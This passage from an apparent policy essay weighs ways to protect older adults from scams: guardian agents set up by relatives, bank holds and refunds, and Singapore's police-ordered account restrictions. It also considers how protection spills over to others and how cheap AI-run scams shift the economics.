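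The effect was small, but it didn't depend on anyone noticing or believing a warning. That helps with people who reject warnings, though it is a drawback for anyone worried about who controls the filter. These users had also agreed to take part, and someone who enjoys angry posts might switch the filter off.

### Protection that somebody else sets up

Relatives already deal with a lot of fraud on behalf of older people. In 2024, someone else submitted 15.8% of the reports the FTC received directly about people aged 80 and over, compared with 2.1% for people in their 30s. The median loss in those reports was $6,000 for the oldest group. Families may get involved mainly when the loss is large, or may find out only after it has grown.

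A daughter could install a guardian on her father's phone in ten minutes, and interviews by Ray and colleagues suggest that he might accept it from her. But helpers also have to opt in. ISPreview reported in 2019 that among British parents of children aged 5 to 15 who used a smartphone, 56% knew of at least one of three tools for restricting apps, but only 29% used any. Use of home internet filters by parents of three- and four-year-olds had fallen from 39% to 29% in a year. Each new group of parents has to learn about the tools, so publicity has to continue even after it has worked.

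Nearly two thirds of scam victims send the money within 24 hours, according to the survey reported by PYMNTS. A son who checks his mother's messages on Sundays would usually be too late, so the guardian would have to alert him at once or delay the payment until he could respond.

Helpers can also exploit the people they help. AARP estimated in 2023 that people over 60 in the United States lost $28.3 billion a year to financial exploitation, and that people they knew took 72% of it. The estimate is rough, but it is a strong argument against giving one relative full access to somebody's messages and money. A guardian agent could alert the relative to a suspicious transfer without revealing the rest of the account or letting them make payments.

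Banks can protect people who have no such relative. They see every payment, though not the conversation that led to it. Since 2018, American brokers have had to ask customers to name a trusted contact, although customers can refuse. Brokers may also temporarily hold a withdrawal if they suspect someone is exploiting a customer aged 65 or over, or a younger adult with an impairment. In Britain, since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims of fraudulent transfers, up to £85,000, which gives them a financial reason to stop these payments before they go through.

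Singapore has gone further with its Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025. Police can order banks to restrict the account of someone who is likely to pay a scammer and will not listen to warnings. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it. For the adults it covers, the restriction is a default that the police can change but they cannot. If the son of the man with the "AI Robot" investment had called the police, an order could have blocked any payments the man made after his son warned him.

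Such a power is easier to justify against fraud than against other bad decisions, but police can be wrong, and 30 days without normal access to one's own money is a serious hardship. It also depends on somebody noticing the fraud. Gault reports that young people in the Gallup study who had no friendships of any kind stood out most for lacking a trusted adult outside their family. A system that relies on helpers will tend to miss isolated people, whom romance scammers find easiest to approach.

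### Effects on people without protection

One person's protection can make others safer, as spam reports do, and can make crime less profitable. In a 1998 paper, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities where many owners had installed it. Those owners received less than a tenth of the total benefit. If user-side agents work the same way, too few people will install them voluntarily, because most of the benefit goes to others.

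The effect reverses if scammers can recognise and avoid protected people. Suppose 35% of people have an agent and scammers avoid all of them but send as many messages as before. Everyone else then receives 54% more scam attempts (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54), so protection may only shift losses to them without reducing the total. Hidden protection is therefore better for the public than an agent that announces itself to every caller.

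Deterrence will probably be weaker against AI than it was against car thieves. Suppose a scammer earns an average of $50 for each person targeted, and protection prevents a share p of those earnings. Scamming stays profitable as long as

$50 × (1 − p) > cost per target

In a hypothetical example, a scam earns an average of $50 per target without protection, and a human operator's time costs $30 per target. The scam becomes unprofitable once protection prevents more than 40% of the earnings. If an AI can do the same work for $1, protection has to prevent more than 98%. As AI makes scams cheaper, people without protection can therefore rely less on other people's agents to drive scammers out of business.
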